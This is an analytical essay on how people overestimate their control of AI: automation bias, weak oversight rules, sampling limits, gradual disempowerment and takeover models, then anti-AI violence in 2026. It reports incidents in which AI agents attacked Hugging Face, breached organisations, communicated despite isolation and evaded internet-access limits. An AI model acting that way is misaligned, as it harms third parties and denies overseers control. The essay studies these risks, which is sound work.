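The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" in a 1975 paper that reported six experiments. In one of them, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar each. Some chose their ticket and others took one they were given. When an experimenter later asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. In another experiment, men bet on who would draw the higher card. They bet about 16 cents a round against a nervous, badly dressed opponent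 and 11 cents against a confident, well-dressed one.

Langer concluded that people treat chance as skill when a situation has features they associate with skill, such as choice, competition, familiarity and active involvement. In the lottery study, people may instead have asked a high price for a ticket they chose because they would feel foolish if they sold it and it won. That explanation doesn't work as well for the card game.

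AI products have several of the features on Langer's list. The user picks a model, writes instructions in ordinary language and clicks to approve each step. Some of this is actual control, since the instructions change what the system does. But users may also conclude that the system would stop if they told it to, and these features are poor evidence of that.

In 2004 *The New York Times* reported that New York City had deactivated most of its pedestrian buttons years earlier, when computers took over the traffic lights. People kept pressing them, and the lights still changed. A person who presses a button and then gets what she wants can't tell whether the button did anything.

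It is also hard to tell whether people control an AI system that wants to do what they ask. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that her stop command works, and an agent then completes 1,000 tasks as instructed. If an agent that ignored stop commands would also have completed them, she has no reason to change her estimate. She would learn more by telling the agent to stop once, during a task it was about to finish, though a system that behaves well only when inspected could still pass that test.

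### Approval without scrutiny

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they follow its wrong advice despite evidence against it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes how London police officers reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them correct at three times the true rate. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a clearly wrong match, the first known arrest of this kind in the United States.

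People also defer when their own safety is at stake. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how much people defer to a chatbot. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from a test on which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some questions and wrong on others. Participants were free to ignore it but consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive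 surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

Relying on the assistant may have been reasonable. If these effects stayed the same whatever its error rate, people would gain overall from an assistant that was right on more than 37.5% of questions (25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625). But using the assistant also made participants more confident, even after errors. In a later experiment, paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not eliminate the pattern.

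Confidence in a chatbot's answer and a feeling of control over the chatbot are different, but they have a similar effect on a reviewer, because a reviewer who is sure that an answer is right has no reason to veto it.

Reviewers may also do worse as the system improves. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They therefore missed 35 targets per 1,000 images in the first case, but only 3 in the second. Similarly, fewer errors may get past the reviewer of a very accurate AI system, even though she catches a smaller share of them. That trade-off is good if the errors are accidental and about equally serious, but bad if her main job is to stop a single disastrous act.

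### Rules that require a reviewer

Green examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They were 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about disputed risk-scoring tools used in criminal justice and child welfare. He found that officials present the human reviewer as the safeguard that makes the algorithm acceptable, but rarely cite evidence that reviewers can oversee it effectively.

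Some rules restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can satisfy these by having an official approve whatever the machine recommends. Other rules let officials override the algorithm's advice, but research suggests that people usually override it in the wrong cases. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

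The strictest rules call for "meaningful" oversight, which none of them defines. Under these rules, reviewers are generally supposed to understand how the algorithm reached its result. Yet several studies that Green cites found that explanations made people trust an algorithm's advice more, even when the advice was wrong. Training reviewers and telling them to verify the system did not remove automation bias.

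The judges had actual control because they could reject the advice, and they often did, with bad results. The London officers could also have rejected more matches than they did. Green's evidence therefore includes both people who don't use their control and people who use it badly. A rule that encourages more overrides could reduce the first problem while making the second worse.

Green thinks these policies give officials and the public a false sense of security. His example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the state's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because, it said, the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by influencing the judge, so there is no reason to use one that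 never changes a sentence. He thinks the promise of discretion distracted the court from asking whether the tool belonged in sentencing.

Green infers the false sense of security from the gap between what the policies promise and what reviewers can do. He gives much stronger evidence about reviewers' performance than about how safe people felt.

### Blame without power

A reviewer who cannot prevent errors can still be blamed for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The human operator of a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Elish notes in her 2019 paper, quoted in The Straits Times, that this can happen by accident or by design.

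In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own computer was driving, and had not designed that computer to alert the driver when braking was needed. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She could have watched the road and braked, but she had no influence over the decisions that left her as the last safeguard.

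Green sees the same shift in government, where oversight rules move responsibility from the agency leaders who choose an algorithm to the front-line staff who use it. Agencies and vendors then have less reason to fix a faulty algorithm. Passengers or welfare claimants may feel safer because a person is watching, even though that person knows how little she can do. When something goes wrong, the public may also direct its anger at her rather than at the people who could change the system.

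### Systems too fast or too numerous to review

Some AI systems act too quickly for anyone to review each action. The Straits Times gives the example of military systems that leave the final decision to a person but cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to minutes or seconds. Companies have a milder version of the problem. Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to approve changes that junior and mid-level engineers make with AI, but senior engineers have limited time to read code.

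Instead of checking every action, a company can check a sample. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer looks at 1% of them, chosen at random. If one action is harmful, she has a 1% chance of seeing it. If 100 are harmful, she has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Sampling therefore works for detecting repeated harmful actions but rarely catches a single one, and the reviewer sees any harmful action only after the agent has taken it.

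She could also ask another AI system to check everything, but then people's control would depend on the second system, which they cannot fully check either. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think that AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and that any review of AI decisions in government may depend on yet more AI.

### Losses of control that people discovered late

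A stop button is useful only after somebody notices a reason to press it. Several incidents in 2026 show how long that can take.

OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. This was nine days after the attack began, long enough for an agent taking one action per second to take more than 777,000 actions.

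METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. It also reported that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. A person would need 583 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, to review all the messages and files at 30 seconds each. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks.

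The delay was longer at Anthropic. On 30 July, the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during faulty security tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. The public was unaware of these incidents until the companies disclosed them, but the developers may have discovered them well before then, so the dates give only an upper limit on how long the developers were unaware.

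In each case people regained control once they knew about the incident, which would count against calling these losses permanent. OpenAI also acted faster later. After an agent got around limits on its internet access on 20 September, the company stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had announced a much wider pause. But between the start of an incident and its discovery, the developers had a working off switch but didn't know they needed it, so they probably felt about as much in control as they had the week before.

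### Reliance that grows by small steps

People can also lose control without any incident. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. Even if developers check before launch that no single answer could do much harm, later conversations will change how much harm an answer could do.

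Suppose a user checks 90% of a system's answers in the first week. She finds few mistakes, so each week she checks a tenth less than the week before. After 20 weeks she checks about 11%. If checking always catches an error, she let through 10% of the system's errors at first and now lets through 89%. The system hasn't changed, and she never decided to hand anything over to it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They count a person as disempowered when her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a person believed or did afterwards.

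The most common kind of severe case, in which a conversation could seriously distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users asked the AI for the exact wording of romantic messages, often across 50 to 100 exchanges, and apparently sent them with little or no change. A few users regretted sending messages the AI had drafted and said "it wasn't me".

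Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than the average conversation. Their approval therefore doesn't show that they were still deciding for themselves, and a company that trains its models on user approval could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also found that such conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell why, though one possibility is that the people who leave feedback changed.

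Not everyone in these conversations felt in control. Some users addressed the AI as "Master" and asked its permission for basic daily decisions. They seem to have given up control knowingly and willingly, so in their case not feeling in control led to submission, with no sign of hostility.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles, the systems will no longer depend on people, and people will be less able to steer them. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes already tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them.

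In this account, people can lose control without any AI system seizing power. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that delegate more to AI, and countries face similar pressure from rival countries. Changes in one part of society also speed up changes in others, such as when firms that profit from automation lobby against limits on it.

People might barely notice their loss of influence at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment" in which people become richer while their influence shrinks. If people's income doubled while the economy grew tenfold, their share would fall to a fifth of what it had been. But most people would compare their income with last year's and feel better off. Citizens would still vote and politicians would still make decisions, but AI systems would advise the politicians, draft the laws and carry them out.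 Crime and corruption might fall. Later, people might struggle to afford land, energy or food.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, have tried to make this kind of loss measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, and minimal if losing any member would end that power. Their model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

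Take a committee of five people that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten of them, all human. Now replace the members with AI systems one at a time:

| Humans | AI systems | All-human coalitions | Coalitions that include an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose AI systems replace the members of a five-person committee one at a time, and the committee decides by majority vote. The first replacement leaves people with four of the five seats but removes six of the ten all-human groups of three that could win a vote. After the second, people still have a majority, but all three must agree to win without an AI. After the third, they cannot win without one, and the three AI systems can decide everything by themselves.

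Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three ways people lose influence: fewer people take part in decisions, AI systems become members of the deciding group, or AI systems choose which options people see. The last is the hardest to notice. If an AI system cuts ten options to two before five people vote, the same ten human coalitions still exist, but none can choose an option the system removed. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says the process might feel like "a convenience, a relief".

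In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Boudreaux gives reasons why people might never recover from it. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be difficult. A human dictator, as a decisive coalition of one, would also fit the description of the end state, so it matters a great deal who belongs to the last coalition. The formal result also doesn't show how close any real institution is to the end state. RAND is developing "agency audits" to estimate how new AI models affect human decision-making.

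### Whether people would go along with it

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed 386 technology experts, and many of the more than 160 who wrote detailed essays thought that many or most people would simply accept the influence of AI systems. Of those surveyed, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and society within ten years, and 56% expected advanced AI to eventually influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. These are forecasts by people who follow the subject closely, and the sample isn't representative, even of experts.

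Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down, and that the society they describe slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He thinks people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, and that this has often changed the course of technologies. He expects serious social conflict before AI reaches its most advanced stage, triggered by people's expectation that it will.

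If Jedlička is right, conflict over AI could help preserve actual control. Strikes, protests and lost elections make it harder to push people aside. A feeling of control that prevented violence might also prevent this resistance, bringing society closer to the passive one that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But resistance can fail or be aimed at the wrong target. Jedlička gives historical analogies for his view but doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed.

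*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, raises a different objection. Even if nobody earned wages, somebody would still own the companies and computers, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. A few people would probably become very powerful. The essay's rough guess is that everyone losing power even though developers solve alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It asks why the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose control when honest and extremely capable AI advisers could warn them.

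This is a strong reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but the rest of the population would still have lost control to other people.

The same essay argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people could use AI to help, but this depends on somebody noticing the problem. In the essay's own best case for gradual disempowerment, many people prefer AI systems that keep them comfortable by playing down the danger, and they dismiss warnings from people who choose more truthful systems.

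### When a feeling of control is accurate

People can delegate a task without losing control. A patient doesn't direct her surgeon's hands, but she can ask questions, refuse the operation or go elsewhere. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes more generally that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Sharma and colleagues don't consider people disempowered if they rely on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars. Counting delegated decisions would therefore exaggerate how much control people have lost.

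People's feelings about control also respond to the facts they are given. Participants in the British experiment discussed earlier recognised a loss of control when somebody described it to them. The illusions in this section mostly arise when people get such information late or not at all.

A feeling of control is most likely to be accurate when people use the control often and see the result immediately. Drivers are usually right that their brakes work, because they brake every few minutes. Hardly anyone stops an AI agent in the middle of important work, so the belief that it would stop is much less tested.

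Practice and training can narrow this gap. The Straits Times reports that airlines have learned from past disasters to teach pilots how automated systems fail, and to encourage them to fly by hand at times to keep their skills. Green, who is pessimistic about oversight in general, cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He would require agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

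Counting overrides is not enough to show that people are in control. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, but that number can fall either because reviewers have stopped checking or because the system has improved. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and two reviewers each override 20 decisions, a rate of 2%. One catches 18 of the wrong decisions, while the other picks at random and catches 0.4 on average.

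An agency could tell them apart by planting errors. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted errors, her true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 78% and 97%. Regular tests may also keep her alert, because she encounters errors more often.

Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch mistakes that somebody has thought of. A reviewer who is good at spotting them may still miss something new, or something that a capable AI system has carefully hidden. The tests would also have to measure how quickly people can stop the system after spotting a problem. If an agency published its results, including the bad ones, the public could base its feeling of control on how well the reviewers perform.

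## Public hostility and violence over AI so far

Most Americans feel they have little control over AI, and half are more concerned than excited about its spread. By late 2026, the United States had seen a few attacks on people over AI, none fatal, and a larger amount of vandalism. That is less violence than the simplest reading of the argument would imply, given these attitudes. In every case people attacked other people or their property, so these were conflicts over AI rather than human–AI conflict.

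### Worry about AI and the wish for a say

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half said they were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Another 10% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally. The Week's *AI*, a press round-up from April 2026, reported that 26% of Americans see AI as a positive force.

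Pollsters ask about jobs more often than about losing control. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 US adults in August 2025, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% were concerned about the electricity it uses. In a YouGov poll two months earlier, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. This last figure doesn't measure fear of supersession, since people could be superseded and survive, and someone who fears a machine-made plague may never have thought about AI outranking humans. Still, the higher figure for jobs matches the survey of employees described earlier, who worried more about changes to their work than about losing control.

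In August 2024, Pew asked 5,410 adults more directly about control. About six in ten said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their own lives, and 55% wanted more control. The question was about personal choice, such as whether a bank or an employer uses AI on someone, not about whether anyone could stop an AI system that misbehaved.

Many people want governments to control AI on their behalf. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 US adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development.

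All of these surveys predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, so the public may be more worried now.

Opposition to data centres is more widespread than fear of extinction. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, reported in July that seven in ten Americans in a Gallup poll opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area. It also found protests in both Republican and Democratic states. But many opponents object to the water use, electricity bills or pollution, and might object equally to a factory with the same effects. Their opposition does not necessarily mean that they believe AI will surpass humans.

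### The attacks and where the cases stand

Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved a zoning change for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. Gibson had publicly supported the project, which many residents opposed. Police called the shooting a targeted attack, and the FBI joined the investigation. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), a Brazilian news report published on 24 October, recorded no arrest.

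Four days after that shooting, a firebomb set fire to the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters with kerosene, struck the glass doors with a chair and told guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. Nobody was hurt at either place.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists the federal charges as attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. The heavier state charges include two counts of attempted murder, because the district attorney alleges that the defendant tried to kill both Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov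 cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

A prosecutor told the court that Moreno-Gama had planned for weeks, acquiring a gun and ammunition and driving from Texas to find Altman (Courthouse News). But his public defender, Diamond Ward, called the attack "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they suspected might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

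The court heard on 8 July that the defendant has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment instead of prosecution. Ward said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported. Exame's October account mentions his not-guilty pleas but no verdict.

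Two days after the firebombing, police arrested a man and a woman in their twenties who had allegedly fired a gun outside Altman's house. The Swiss news site cash.ch reported that it was unclear whether they had been aiming at him, and that investigators had found no proven links between the suspects in the April cases.

In June, the FBI said it had stopped a plot to attack a martial-arts event at the White House with explosive drones. The Department of Justice listed opposition to AI data centres among the motives, according to The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026). But it would be a stretch to call this a plot over AI. In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (2026), Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism, describes an affidavit alleging that one suspect had been in contact with an "ultra-religious and anti-government"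 group that complained about data centres' use of water, among other things.

| Incident in 2026 | Grievance, as reported | Legal position, as last reported |
|---|---|---|
| Shots at Gibson's house, 6 April | A local data centre | No arrest (October) |
| Firebomb at Altman's house, 10 April | Human extinction | Not-guilty pleas to state and federal charges (October) |
| Gunfire outside Altman's house, 12 April | Unknown | Two arrests (April) |
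| Plot against the White House event, June | Several, possibly including data centres | Federal case, plot foiled (June) |

Vandalism is more common. By early September, people in the United States had destroyed more than 240 Flock Safety cameras, which use AI to read number plates. In July, members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with hydrogen peroxide and acetic acid at a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands.

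### What the attackers wanted

Moreno-Gama's alleged motive comes closest to the argument. He was carrying a document called *Your Last Warning*, in which he wrote of humanity's "imminent extinction" through AI, called for killing AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. He presented his attack as proof of his commitment. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Prosecutors allege OpenAI firebomber tried to kill CEO Sam Altman* (2026), he ended by telling Altman to treat surviving "by some miracle" as a divine sign to redeem himself.

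This resembles the reasoning of de Garis's Terrans, who kill the builders while they still can. But it is a preventive attack on people, motivated by fear of death. Step 3 of the argument describes humiliation at being outranked by a machine, and nothing reported from the document suggests that he felt this. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, the case is also weak evidence of how an ordinary frightened person would behave.

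The shooter in Indianapolis left a three-word message opposing data centres. The attacker may have hated AI or the prospect of higher bills, and nobody can say which until police identify them. The people who broke cameras seem mostly to object to surveillance, in which people use machines to watch other people.

Economic anger is a separate cause. The Soufan Center (2025) found that calls to destroy data centres "before they destroyed people's livelihoods" were among the most common themes in online discussions hostile to them. This reasoning is also preventive, but the feared harm is lost income. The Soufan Center warned that the perceived effect of AI on jobs might matter more than the real one. It cited Nepal, where demonstrators angry about corruption and unemployment burned a data centre that had nothing to do with AI in 2025 and disrupted internet access across the country.

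These differences affect which remedy could work. A vote on zoning gives the residents of Indianapolis control over what they object to, but it doesn't help a man who expects extinction, because the company can train the same model somewhere else. For him, control would mean having a credible way to stop dangerous AI systems anywhere. A worker who fears for her job may want neither and care more about a guaranteed income.

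Fear of extinction has also produced organised movements that reject violence. Before the attack, Moreno-Gama asked on the online forum of the protest group Stop AI whether he could talk about violence there. The moderators told him that this would get him banned, and he did not return. Valerie Sizemore, who helps lead the group, told reporters that violence would solve nothing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump, nevertheless blamed the rhetoric of groups such as Stop AI and PauseAI, saying it had always had the potential to cause violence.

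Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist who studies terrorism, puts more of the blame on the industry. He thinks that executives who describe AI as inevitable and certain to change everything leave vulnerable people desperate. If he is right, the executives' message strengthens the belief that AI is overtaking people and weakens the belief that anyone can do anything about it. Nobody has measured how much the executives' or the protesters' messages contributed to the attacks.

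### Two studies of the threat

The most careful assessment of the violence so far is *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published in October 2026. It reviews the attacks to date and compares them with how other causes turned violent, though it has very few AI cases to compare.

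As Exame reports, CSIS defines terrorism as violence by people outside government who intend to kill, and to promote a political goal by intimidating or coercing a wider public. It found that the attacks on Gibson's and Altman's houses both met this definition. That finding depends on the attackers' intentions. In one case a court has not yet settled what they were, and in the other investigators have to infer them from bullet holes and a note. CSIS found no organisation behind the attacks and no campaign of separate attackers inspiring one another. It concluded that opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism, but that two attacks do not amount to a wave.

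CSIS thinks one factor that could change this is a belief that peaceful means do not work. It gives the example of South Africa, where in 1960 police shot protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the African National Congress. Members of the party concluded that peaceful politics had become impossible, and the next year they set up an armed wing that sabotaged government buildings and infrastructure.

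The example supports a narrower claim than step 5. The South African government had closed off peaceful politics and black South Africans could not vote, so their belief that they lacked control was accurate. Merely making them feel better represented would have left the cause of the conflict in place. By contrast, Americans who oppose a data centre can still sue, protest and vote out the council.

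Other factors on CSIS's list have little to do with control. People in small radical groups may turn violent to win one another's approval, and attackers may copy earlier ones. Established extremists may also take up the issue. White supremacists in Michigan and Texas have already combined opposition to data centres with antisemitic banners and stickers.

CSIS also considered movements that stayed mostly peaceful. The most useful comparison is the Cold War campaign against nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Many of its members feared the end of civilisation and had no personal control over the weapons. Some destroyed property, but few tried to kill anyone. People can therefore fear extinction and be powerless to prevent it without starting a campaign of murder.

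Abrams also wrote the second study, *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (GNET, November 2026). GNET is a research network that studies how extremists use technology. Abrams examines selected examples of hostile material on social media and argues that such material may lead to violence. She distinguishes extremists whose whole aim is to destroy a technology, or the industrial system, from those who add hostility to technology to an existing cause. The second group uses AI as a recruiting theme, and solving the problem of AI would not change their main aim.

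Her examples show what extremists post. She chose them as illustrations, so they can't show how many people saw the posts and did nothing. We would need that number to estimate how dangerous the posts are.

Abrams traces modern anti-technology extremism to Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, who sent and planted bombs between 1978 and 1995. Kaczynski's case for violence explicitly included the claim that the industrial system was already beyond human control. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on this kind of extremism, says that Kaczynski is more popular now than during his attacks. Lubrano rejects the label "lone wolf" for the April attackers because he thinks they belong to a common online culture. Moreno-Gama had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of a health insurer in 2024. The post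 suggests that people can borrow a method from outside the movement. This doesn't contradict CSIS, which looked for attackers on AI targets copying one another.

Abrams also cites a 2026 study that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among US adults. This is the closest to direct evidence for step 4, but it has two weaknesses. First, other traits could produce both the fear and the support for violence. Maese and Ritter's *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.*, a Gallup report, found that young people were more likely than others to accept political violence, and that acceptance correlated with social isolation. Isolated people may also be more afraid of technology.

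The second weakness is that far more people approve of violence than commit it. In the Gallup report, 16% of Americans said violence was sometimes acceptable for a political goal. That would be more than 40 million adults, while CSIS counted two attacks. Approval of violence in general may also be falling as hostility to AI grows. A preliminary paper listed in *Political Violence*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, reports lower support for political violence in the United States in mid-2026.

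Fear is a poor way to identify attackers. If about half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, there are more than 60 million worried people for each of the two attacks. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* recommends that analysts look instead for a specific target, scouting, the ability to carry out an attack and steps towards one. It warns that dismissing every online threat as empty talk is also risky.

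### Whether votes and blocked projects reduce violence

Several people who study the attacks agree with Platformer that political control would help. Abrams wants governments to answer the public's concerns and limit their monitoring to signs of violent intent. She objects that police have begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible threat to national security. Lubrano told The Guardian that when authorities fail to regulate, "people affected are going to take action", as quoted in AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence*.

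*Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80000_Hours, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this might work. Sun, a journalist, says that when American factories automated in the twentieth century, most had unions. The owners had to negotiate with union leaders, and could offer safer work and wages that rose with output. Office workers today mostly have no union to bargain for them when an employer brings in AI, so in her view their anger comes out in booing at graduation ceremonies, protests at data centres and occasionally violence.

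The factory workers in Sun's comparison had a say, but they also got higher pay during a long boom. If the pay kept them calm, a say without it would not have the same effect. Sun partly acknowledges this when she says that anger will keep finding an outlet until people believe they will share in the gains from AI.

Opponents of data centres have some power. The Week reported that Americans had stopped or delayed $64 billion of projects in two years. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, had published the same total in 2025, with $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. It then counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed local politicians who had approved a data centre. In April 2026, The Week expected Maine to become the first state to ban data centres.

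Residents who block a project gain actual control over a piece of land but hardly any over AI, because the developer can build in the next county. A moratorium might calm a town without making anyone safer from AI systems. Voters in Festus punished the people who approved the project, which may deter other councils, but removing a politician does not by itself cancel a permit.

The individual cases support different conclusions. The shooting in Indianapolis came five days after residents lost the zoning decision, as we would expect if people turn to violence when peaceful means fail. But the decision also put Gibson in the news and made him an obvious target, and all but one of the opponents who lost did nothing violent. Moreno-Gama had found a protest group and left it because it would not discuss violence. A peaceful outlet was not enough for him, although this one let him speak without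 giving him any power to stop anything.

Counting attacks in places with and without a vote would not settle the matter either, because angry towns are more likely to demand a vote in the first place. Suppose that researchers study 2,000 towns with a planned data centre and record whether anyone makes a violent threat. Half of the towns are furious about the project and half are only mildly annoyed:

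| | Towns that hold a vote | Towns that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Furious towns | 800 towns, 80 with threats (10%) | 200 towns, 40 with threats (20%) |
| Mildly annoyed towns | 200 towns, 2 with threats (1%) | 800 towns, 16 with threats (2%) |
| All towns | 1,000 towns, 82 with threats (8.2%) | 1,000 towns, 56 with threats (5.6%) |

In this invented example, a vote halves the risk in both kinds of town. But towns that vote have more threats overall because most of them were already furious. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that voting increases threats. If councils allow a vote only where they expect a polite debate, the opposite bias can occur, making votes look more effective than they are.

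Violence may also be the reason a project is blocked, for example if a shooting frightens a council into dropping it. Serious attacks are so rare that their absence proves little. If each of 50 towns had a 1% chance of an attack in a given year, there would be a 61% chance of no attack in any of them (0.99⁵⁰).

Researchers could do better by comparing towns where opponents narrowly won a vote with towns where they narrowly lost, since such towns should be similar in other ways. That would measure the effect of winning a vote but not the effect of having one, because every town in the comparison had a vote. This matters for step 5, since people who keep losing votes may feel less in control than before.

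Technology companies have bought more protection for their executives. Veilleux-Lepage expects attackers to turn to people without guards as a result, especially the local officials who approve AI facilities. The Soufan Center (2026) says this has already begun, with activists directing abusive campaigns at local officials. If such attacks make fewer people willing to serve on councils or hold open hearings, they will weaken the peaceful means of control that might have prevented violence.

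### Machine-breaking in the nineteenth century

English workers attacked machines on a far larger scale two centuries ago. The machines had no goals, so this was also a conflict among people, in which workers attacked the machines to put pressure on the owners.

The Luddites were textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816, first in Nottinghamshire, where they wrecked frames that employers used to make cheap stockings at low wages. They had few lawful ways to bargain, because Parliament had banned trade unions and most workers could not vote. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Luddites shot and killed William Horsfall, a Yorkshire mill owner, that April, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January.

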